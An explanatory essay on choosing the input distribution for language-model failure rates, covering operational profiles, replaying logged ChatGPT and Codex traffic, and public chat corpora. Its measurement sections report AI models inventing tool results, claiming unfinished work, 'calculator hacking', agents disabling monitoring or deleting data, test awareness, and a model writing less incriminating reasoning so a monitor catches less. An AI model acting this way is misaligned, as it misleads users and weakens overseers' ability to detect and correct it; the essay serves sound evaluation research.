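# Choosing the input distribution for language model failure rates

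## What a failure rate is measured over

Developers, regulators and researchers want to know how often a large language model does something it should not, such as inventing a legal citation or explaining how to make a poison. They usually express this as a failure rate, such as one bad response in 1,000. The rate means little without a description of the queries it covers, because the same model can fail once in 100,000 queries from office workers and once in 100 queries from people who want to make a poison.

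A query here is the text the model responds to, which includes a user's message and any conversation before it. The model writes its response by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and picking among them at random, so the same query can get different answers. A grader, either a person or another model working from written criteria, decides whether the response counts as a failure. The failure rate is the probability that one response fails when the query comes from a stated probability distribution. Someone has to choose this distribution, called the reference distribution, which covers both the queries and the conditions they arrive under.

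### An average over queries and conditions

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so each query has its own probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sending the query many times and calculating the share of responses that show the behaviour. Many queries in the paper had a small but non-zero elicitation probability, below 1 in 100. These included some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) that the model refused on most attempts. A single response without the unwanted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a query is safe.

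The failure rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each query turns up:

R = Σ D(x, s) · p(x, s)

In this formula, x is a query and s is the serving conditions, which include the system prompt (instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message), the decoding settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is) and any filters or tools around the model. D(x, s) is the reference distribution, which gives the share of all traffic that consists of query x arriving under conditions s. The term p(x, s) is the elicitation probability of that query under those conditions, for a fixed definition of failure. The failure rate R is the sum (Σ) of D(x, s) times p(x, s) over every combination of x and s. Nobody can list every possible query, so testers draw a sample from D and use the share of failures in it to estimate R.

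The model and the software around it determine p. D is a fact about users and operators, or an assumption about them, so we can't learn it by studying the model.

A failure rate also depends on the unit it is measured over and on how finely D describes a query. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that a task such as settling a billing dispute may run over several turns, so a rate per response and a rate per task are different quantities. If every conversation holds ten responses, 1.2 failures per 100,000 responses could mean as many as 12 failed conversations per 100,000. A list of topics with percentages leaves part of D unspecified unless it also records how people phrase and format their requests, because two wordings of the same request can have very different elicitation probabilities. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues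 in which changing the formatting of the prompt, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

Grader errors also affect the measured failure rate, and they matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose the true rate is 1.2 per 100,000, and the grader catches every real failure but also flags one in 10,000 acceptable responses. The measured rate will be about 11 per 100,000, and about 10 of those 11 will be grader errors.

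### How far the mix can move the rate

An example with made-up numbers shows the size of the effect. A model fails on 1 in 1,000,000 ordinary queries, 1 in 10,000 sensitive ones (such as questions about medication doses) and 1 in 100 outright harmful requests. The model, the grader and the serving conditions stay fixed, and only the traffic changes.

| Kind of query | Chance of failure | Mostly ordinary use | More harmful requests | Harmful requests only |
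|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.9% | 98% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Failures per 100,000 queries | | about 1.2 | about 10 | 1,000 |

In the mostly ordinary mix, 100,000 queries produce about 1.2 failures on average: 0.1 from the 98,900 ordinary queries, 0.1 from the 1,000 sensitive ones, and 1 from the 100 harmful requests. If the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the harmful requests alone produce 10 failures. If the same model is tested only on harmful requests, it fails 1,000 times per 100,000 queries, more than 800 times the rate in ordinary use.

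Harmful requests make up a thousandth of the traffic in the ordinary mix but account for more than four-fifths of the failures. An analyst could badly misjudge the balance between cooking and coding questions with little effect on the overall failure rate, but assuming a harmful share of 0.1% when it was really 0.2% would understate the rate by almost half. The harmful share is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 queries from this mix has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no harmful requests.

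### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call the frequency of each kind of demand in actual use the operational profile. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces the concept to a 1987 book on software reliability by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto, who wanted testing to be as realistic as possible and reliability measurements to reflect that realism.

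Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the operational profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In a telephone service example from Musa's (1999) slides, 18% of operations are answered voice calls with no pager, 17% are unanswered ones, 15% are fax calls, and other operations make up the rest. The team must write down what counts as a failure before testing begins. A tester then picks test cases in the profile's proportions and records how long the software runs between failures, continuing until the failure rate is low enough at the desired level of confidence. According to Musa and Ackerman, if testers select cases at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the one users see in the field. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gives a systematic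 procedure for determining the profile and recommends dividing development effort among functions according to their use.

Ordinary software can have a failure probability even though a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly which inputs will arrive, or which of the untried ones would trigger a fault. In the formula above, p is always 0 or 1 for such a program, and R is the share of use that lands on failing inputs. A language model adds a second source of chance, because p can also take any value between 0 and 1. Zhao's view is that the old concepts carry over but the modelling gets much harder, and the formula supports at least the first claim.

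An operational profile is a reference distribution that describes real use. It is the natural choice for many claims, but not all.

### Finding faults and estimating how often they occur

Developers do much of their testing of language models without an operational profile, and for good reason. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can remove their causes, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in service and checks whether its failure probability is low enough. The distinction is older than language models. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) drew it in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, using the names debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester goes straight to the suspicious cases, while an operational tester runs the program on the inputs it will receive in service and waits for failures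 to appear.

The classic evidence that these are different tasks comes from Edward Adams, who studied failure reports for nine widely used IBM products in the 1980s. About a third of the faults belonged to a class that caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reworked the data and found that this third accounted for only 0.8% of the failures a typical user would meet. Faults that surfaced at least once every five years made up 1.4% of the fixes but 53.7% of the failures. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of the 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single five-year fault prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

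A count of faults is very little help in estimating a failure rate. If a red team (a group that attacks a model to find weaknesses) reports 200 successful jailbreaks, the model may be fragile or the team may have been diligent. The count does not estimate R for any population of users, because the team did not sample its prompts from any population's use. Zhao views difficult, challenge-style benchmarks in much the same way, as tests that expose weaknesses but whose makers did not choose the questions to match anyone's pattern of use.

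This argument has two limits. Frankl and colleagues asked which kind of testing leaves a program more reliable after engineers fix the bugs it finds, and concluded that there is no simple answer, because each kind does better under some conditions. Their analysis also weighs a bug only by how often it causes failures, not by how bad those failures are. Severity matters for language models because they are used so heavily that even rare failures occur often. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a billion queries happens daily, which is a serious problem if the failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent.

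### One model under several task mixes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the operational profile to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which presents a method called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated profile. The method estimates success rates for narrow kinds of task, then combines them, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

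In one experiment, they changed only the weights given to two reading-comprehension test sets: BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Its inferred reliability fell substantially as they raised the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 52% and then to 90%. As a rough guide to the scale, weighting the raw scores by hand gives failure rates of about 13%, 28% and 41%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, the failure rate rises only from about 11% to about 15% over the same range.

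A user with the first mix would see little difference between the two models, while a user with the last would see one fail nearly three times as often as the other. Differences in success rate compound over a run of tasks. If the raw scores are exact and the tasks are independent, GPT-4o has about a 26% chance of completing ten tasks in a row without error under the first mix and about 0.5% under the last.

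These profiles were illustrative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not measure how often people ask questions like those in either test set. Their default weights followed the number of questions in each set, which they describe as unsuitable for real deployments. The experiment shows that the mix can matter a great deal for a model with uneven abilities, but it did not measure the mix in real use. Running more questions would not help because, as Zhao observes, extra observations reduce sampling error without making an unrepresentative profile more representative.

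### Average use, the whole deployment, and attack

The right reference distribution depends on what the claim is for. If a company wants to know what its customers will experience on average, D should be their operational profile. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a well-formed claim about a customer-support assistant. The claim specifies the customers, uses one billing-dispute conversation as the unit, and lists the failures that count as severe, such as disclosing private account details. The company accepts a version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of severe failure is below 2.5%. In the example, the estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the version.

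Sometimes the worry is whether a failure will happen at all, anywhere, during the life of a deployment. Jones and colleagues call the probability of this the aggregate risk. If n queries arrive independently from D and each gets one response, it equals

1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

At the earlier example's rate of 1.2 failures per 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 1,000 queries, 70% over 100,000, and nearly 100% over a million. The formula uses the same R as before, but for this kind of claim D has to cover the whole span of the deployment, including its strangest queries, whereas a typical week is often enough for an average. A query that makes up one in a million of all traffic and triggers a disastrous answer half the time adds only 0.05 failures per 100,000 to the average rate, and a test on 10,000 sampled queries would miss it 99 times out of 100. In a deployment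 of a billion queries, it would appear about 1,000 times and cause about 500 failures. Jones and colleagues offer a way to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller sample, but they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so D still has to be chosen.

The operational profile should include harmful requests that arise in ordinary use, at whatever frequency they occur. But no fixed D can describe an attacker who studies the defences and rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because each query depends on the model's last response. Even without rewriting, a person who resends a prompt with a 1-in-100 chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, if the tries are independent. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument that needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning, and warns that a low average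 failure probability does not establish it.

### Where the queries can come from

A tester can get queries for any of these claims from four main sources. Logged deployment traffic records what people sent to an earlier version of the service. It is closest to expected use, but it is private and, as Zhao notes, often has little data from important groups of users. Public chat corpora contain real conversations that anyone can study, but they come from other services and users, and Zhao regards a public dataset as only a proxy until somebody establishes how it relates to the use in question. Synthetic prompts are written by a model in almost any quantity (Jones and colleagues drew 100,000 from a single instruction), and their frequencies reflect the instruction and the model. Curated prompt sets are put together to probe particular failures, and they usually don't show how often anyone would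 send such prompts.

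## Sampling and replaying logged deployment traffic

Logged traffic is the closest thing a developer has to an operational profile of its own users, but the logs contain an old model's answers, and a developer about to release a new model wants to know how often the new one will fail. OpenAI's solution, published in June 2026, is to give the new model the old conversations and grade its responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls this deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with how models behaved in ChatGPT after release.

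In December 2025, three of the team described a forerunner of the method, which they called production evaluations. The newer study uses slightly refined versions of the forerunner's categories of misaligned behaviour. The method is still in use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists it among the company's ways of measuring alignment.

### How the replay works

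The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it. This is the conversation prefix.
2. Give each prefix to the candidate model (the one awaiting release) in an environment as close as possible to the live service, and have it write the next response.
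3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the failures. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic from the new model and compare the two rates.

The first step determines the unit of measurement. A conversation with 40 user messages supplies, on average, 40 times as many prefixes as a conversation with one, so the result is a rate per response, and people who write a lot count for more. A developer who wants to know what share of users will encounter a failure needs to sample differently.

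Each prefix gets one response, which is enough to estimate an average over many thousands of prefixes but not the elicitation probability of any one of them.

In the notation of the earlier formula, the forecast and the rate it tries to predict are

forecast = Σ D_old(x) · p_new(x, s_replay)

actual rate = Σ D_new(x) · p_new(x, s_live)

The model is the same in both lines, but the forecast can still be wrong for two reasons apart from sampling error. People may send the new model different queries from those they sent the old one, or the replay may differ from the live service in its tools, system prompt or other conditions.

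### What one regenerated response leaves out

A prefix from the middle of a conversation contains the old model's replies, and the user's later messages react to them. Suppose the old model wrote that it would keep working in the background, which it could not do, and the user comes back an hour later to ask for the result. The new model now has to respond to a follow-up on a promise it might never have written. Conversely, if the new model has a habit that confuses people by the third message, the old logs contain no conversations with users confused by it.

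The replay also stops after one response, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote. This matters most for failures that build up slowly, such as encouraging harmful emotional dependence on the chatbot, one of the behaviours Williams and colleagues track. A replay can show the new model encouraging dependence in a relationship that the old model helped to form, but not whether the new model would have formed that relationship itself.

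In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is some reassurance that sampling one response from each prefix is enough to estimate the failure rate per response. A developer still can't use those samples to estimate the rate per conversation, because they don't reveal whether failures cluster in a few conversations or spread across many.

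### Whose conversations the sample leaves out

The ChatGPT study excluded some of OpenAI's traffic, and each exclusion rules out some claims readers might otherwise draw from the results.

| Traffic left out | Claims the forecasts cannot support |
|---|---|
| Users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models | Rates for all ChatGPT users |
| Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users do not want to keep | Rates for queries that people prefer to leave no record of |
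| OpenAI employees | Risks from use inside the company |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Rates for organisations on that plan |
| The API, through which other companies build products on the models | Rates in those products, which often have their own system prompts and users |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Rates for agents that edit files and run commands |
| Conversations with file attachments | Rates for work on uploaded documents |

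The study also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer, so the forecasts don't apply to versions that answer straight away.

The check after release can't show whether these omissions made the forecasts less accurate, because Williams and colleagues filtered the real traffic too. They describe their measured rates as most representative of this filtered slice. If the forecast and the outcome agree, the method works for conversations without attachments from consenting ChatGPT users. It might work equally well for a law firm on an Enterprise plan, but the study provides no evidence about that.

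### What privacy rules do to any developer's logs

The attachments are missing because of a technical limit in OpenAI's software, which the company can fix. Privacy is a more lasting constraint, and other developers who replay their users' conversations will face it too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, in accordance with its privacy policy.

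People choose whether to share their data, so those who refuse are not a random sample. If a share u of the traffic is missing, the overall rate is

R = (1 − u) · R_logged + u · R_missing

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of traffic is missing from the logs, and that the model fails 10 times per 100,000 responses on logged traffic and 30 times per 100,000 on the rest. The true rate is 16 per 100,000, but a developer who replays the logs will report 10. Replaying more logged conversations would not correct this bias, and its direction is hard to guess because some people keep a conversation out of the logs when asking for something harmful, while others do so when handling a client's confidential but harmless paperwork.

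Removing personal details from logged queries changes the queries. OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before running its tests. This makes little difference to a question about cooking, but a request for a named person's home address becomes a different request without the name. Replayed logs are therefore poorly suited to estimating how often a model violates the privacy of private individuals.

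The rules can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates as one thing that could change the data available for replay. If a new setting leads a tenth of users to withdraw their conversations, the measured failure rate may change even though the model and its users are the same. Developers can usually count the messages they aren't allowed to read, and publishing the share that each rule excludes would at least show how much traffic a forecast leaves out.

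### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The graders were GPT-5 Thinking models, each with instructions for one of 20 categories. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine cover misaligned behaviour and awareness of being tested. The misaligned behaviours include inventing the results of a tool and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

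They forecast each model's rates in 20 categories from the previous model's conversations, for a total of 60 forecasts across three releases. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real-world results.

Williams and colleagues mainly measure accuracy by the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast ÷ outcome and outcome ÷ forecast. If the outcome is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. A ratio suits failure rates better than a difference does. Forecasting 2 failures per 100,000 when 20 occur is a serious mistake, while forecasting 200 when 218 occur is a good result, although both forecasts are off by 18. To avoid dividing by zero when a sample contains no failures, they estimate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is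 the number of failures and N the number of responses.

Most forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the outcome, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91. Any method that gets the order of magnitude right will have a high correlation, because the categories range from about one failure per 100,000 responses to several hundred. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the GPT-5.4 rates published by Williams and colleagues, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

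Reusing the old rates takes almost no compute, so it is the natural baseline for a replay that needs a lot of compute. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for six of the GPT-5.4 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 outcome | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2 rate | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
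| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation beat the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it had no overall advantage. For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the counts that later turned up. For a forecast f and an observed rate o, both written as probabilities, the score is

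−[o · ln f + (1 − o) · ln(1 − f)]

and lower is better. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than the baseline's, and the test gave no support to the claim that it is more accurate (p = 0.66).

A few common behaviours largely determine this result, because the score penalises an error of a given ratio more heavily when the failure is frequent. The simulation's largest deficit was on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It had an almost equally large advantage on false reports about tools. The simulation would have scored better overall if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have been much further behind if false tool reports were excluded. Twenty categories from one release are not enough to establish which method is better.

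Williams and colleagues point to a more favourable result among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of them, compared with 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. Developers most want to know about the larger changes. But this comparison selects the categories where the old rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, which favours any alternative method.

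Before a release, a developer has only the forecast to judge which rates will change. For eight GPT-5.4 categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of the eight, and the forecast was closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in four. In this small sample, a forecast of a large change was weak evidence that the change would happen, but it was a reason to investigate.

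Comparing two simulations works better for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so a bias that affects both runs can cancel out. Among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the right direction 84% of the time across the three releases. It also did better than OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts where the two overlapped.

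### The worst miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Instead it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Random sampling variation can't explain a miss this large. In 200,000 responses, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases, while a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70.

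Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour the method has found. When Williams and colleagues retrospectively ran the automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it detected this behaviour, so the audit could have warned OpenAI before the release. After GPT-5.4 came out, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in real conversations. The team calculated that it would have caught any new kind that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 responses, assuming it never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is weak, because the audit's one discovery was retrospective and the behaviour was fairly common.

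Replaying logged traffic can show that a failure exists and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often it happens. A few examples are enough to find the failure, but the estimated rate is accurate only if the replay triggers it as often as the live service does.

### Separating the two sources of error

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice, once on prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment and once on prefixes from its own. This splits the error into two factors:

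forecast / outcome = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / outcome)

The first factor compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of unrepresentative queries. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic with its original behavior on that traffic, so it measures how faithful the replay environment is. The factors can offset each other, so a forecast can be right by accident, for example if old prefixes double the rate and a poor environment halves it.

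The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The old prefixes could therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking requires the model to have a browser tool and choose to use it, so even a small difference in how the replay presented that tool could have suppressed the behaviour in almost all cases.

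The prefixes may have mattered less because the models came out one to three months apart and belonged to the same series, so people had few reasons to ask them for different things. A model that could suddenly do a week's work unsupervised would attract requests that no old log contains. Williams and colleagues similarly warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what models can do.

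A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing the result with what actually happened. A simulated run of GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses, against 56.0 in real use, so the replay was already too low before GPT-5.4 came out. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the outcome of 63.4. This correction isn't dependable, because it makes the forecast worse about as often as it improves it across the nine kinds of harmful content for which the paper gives both figures. Even so, a poor match for the old model is a good reason to distrust the forecast for the new one.

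### Replaying agents

The environment becomes much harder to reproduce when the model is an agent, which carries out a task by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Each tool's result is added to the model's input, so the input grows as the agent works, and much of it comes from software instead of the user. The new model may also call tools that the old one never called, so the logs contain no results for those calls.

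A run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and services at the time, which is often impossible to rebuild exactly. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could commit the failures being measured, such as leaking data or deleting files.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4, using them to simulate the deployment of GPT-5.5 inside the company. The tool simulator had four aids:

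- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, in random order, and asked which was real. With a perfect simulator, the judge would pick the simulated continuation half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that guessed at random would also score near 50%, but the 11.6% result shows that this one could detect a poor simulation.

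A replay can look real to a judge and still produce the wrong failure rate. OpenAI checked the rate more directly by replaying GPT-5.4 on the model's own sessions, and reports that the misalignment rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). An automated monitor checked the runs for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

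Giving both models the same tasks prevents differences in traffic from affecting the comparison, but this replay was less convincing than the earlier one. A judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

The result covers only tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could recover, which probably leaves out some work on live systems, where a mistake may do the most damage. All the users were OpenAI employees, and OpenAI warns that the results do not directly measure safety in outside use. The ChatGPT study left out Codex, and both Codex replays used only internal traffic, so none of these figures gives a failure rate for paying Codex customers.

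### The developer as its own examiner

OpenAI ran the simulation, owned the logs, built the models under test and supplied the graders. Williams and colleagues did publish unfavourable results, including that the simulation had no overall advantage and missed calculator hacking, which is a reason to take their other results seriously. But outsiders can't rerun the study on the private conversations. The team tried a public substitute, the WildChat corpus, and found it less accurate.

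Using the same graders before and after release keeps the comparison consistent, but a grader's false alarms can then hide a bad forecast. If false alarms add 10 failures per 100,000 to both measurements, true rates of 1 in the simulation and 4 after release will be measured as 11 and 14, and the forecast will appear to be off by a factor of 1.3 instead of 4. Agreement between forecast and outcome shows that the grader behaved consistently, but OpenAI has to establish its accuracy separately. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

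Another weakness of the graders for misaligned behaviour is that they rely on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. They count a fabricated fact only if that reasoning indicates the model knew it was fabricated. If a newer model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate can fall even though the behaviour hasn't changed.

The monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra could therefore reflect missing evidence rather than less misalignment. The effect is probably smaller for the most destructive actions, since OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can often recognise those from the actions alone. It could be larger for quieter failures, such as deliberately doing poor work, which are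 hard to tell from honest mistakes without the reasoning.

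## Using public chat corpora when logs are private

Regulators, academics and rival companies can't replay ChatGPT's logs, because OpenAI keeps its users' conversations private. They can run the same procedure on conversations that somebody has published. The forecast then becomes

forecast = Σ D_public(x) · p_new(x, s_replay)

where D_public is the mix of queries in the published corpus. How close this comes to the real failure rate depends on who is in the corpus, what they wanted from the chatbot, and what the publishers took out.

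### Two free chatbots

Two of the largest corpora come from free chatbots that researchers ran themselves. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Users didn't need an account, but they first had to agree to the collection of their conversations and then confirm in a pop-up that the team could publish them. The team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. They counted 68 languages, with about 53% of the turns in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian.

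*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from 210,479 IP addresses and in more than 150 languages. They come from a free website that required no account and whose terms of use allowed the conversations to be released. Users could talk to one model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two anonymous models picked at random. Almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model from the family that the site offered by default, and only 7,304 are with GPT-4.

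Missing fields are a bigger problem than old responses, because replaying a conversation replaces the last response. Each WildChat conversation comes with a timestamp, the user's country and state, browser details, the exact model, and a hashed internet address (a code that stands for the address without revealing it). LMSYS-Chat-1M has the text, the model's name, a language tag and the output of a moderation tool. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, a study of how users react when a model refuses a request, points out that the LMSYS release has no timestamps, user identifiers or decoding settings.

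An analyst who finds ten failures in LMSYS-Chat-1M can't tell whether ten people ran into them or one person ran into all ten. The analyst also can't take one conversation from each user, or check whether the mix of queries changed between April and August.

### Who accepts these terms

WildChat's users agreed to publication before they started chatting, so anyone with a confidential contract or an embarrassing symptom had good reason to go elsewhere. But Zhao and colleagues suspect that the service's anonymity also attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that knew their name. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user messages, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

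Sexual messages made up 88.5% of the flagged messages in WildChat, so a large number of flagged messages doesn't guarantee a useful number of every kind. WildChat could have far too many requests for erotica and far too few about weapons, and a single figure for the harmful share would hide both errors.

Where researchers advertise a chatbot also affects who uses it. Zhao and colleagues expect that many of their users work in IT, since Hugging Face is a site for developers, and note that people shared the link on several Reddit forums. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. People testing a model may ask it a riddle they already know the answer to, or try to make it misbehave.

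The mix of inputs can even vary between models on one website. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged at least one user message in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and 23% of those with Vicuna-33B, a larger model in the same family. Users may have heard that the larger model wrote better erotica, or a few persistent people may account for most of the flagged conversations. Nobody can check either explanation because the dataset has no user identifiers.

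Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, with private 2024 logs from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They used a language model to sort conversations by subject and grouped users by how many days they were active. The table shows some of the largest differences between the two datasets for users active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
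|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson compared the subjects of conversations in WildChat and Copilot, and found that WildChat's users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users more than its less active ones. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from WildChat was 0.19 for Copilot's most active users and 0.28 for its least active. They conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI.

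Copilot was offered alongside a search engine, so its users may have asked for quick facts more often than ChatGPT's users do, and the logs cover only its English-language interface. Even so, the comparison is a strong reason not to treat WildChat as a sample of the general public.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of the English conversations in WildChat's first release involve stories, roleplay, fan fiction or erotica, and that a small number of heavy users dominate these conversations. One person asked for versions of the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. This much fiction could raise the measured rate of sexual or violent content and lower the rate of failures that occur only in response to factual questions, such as inventing a source.

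### Conversations that people chose to share

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for these links and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The conversations are in 95 languages and date from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of them and Claude for less than 1%.

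These conversations come from the commercial products themselves, with features such as citations. They average 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat-4.8M. Yan and colleagues argue that people may behave better than usual when they know researchers are watching, and that using conversations people shared afterward avoids this. The moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, less than half the WildChat figure.

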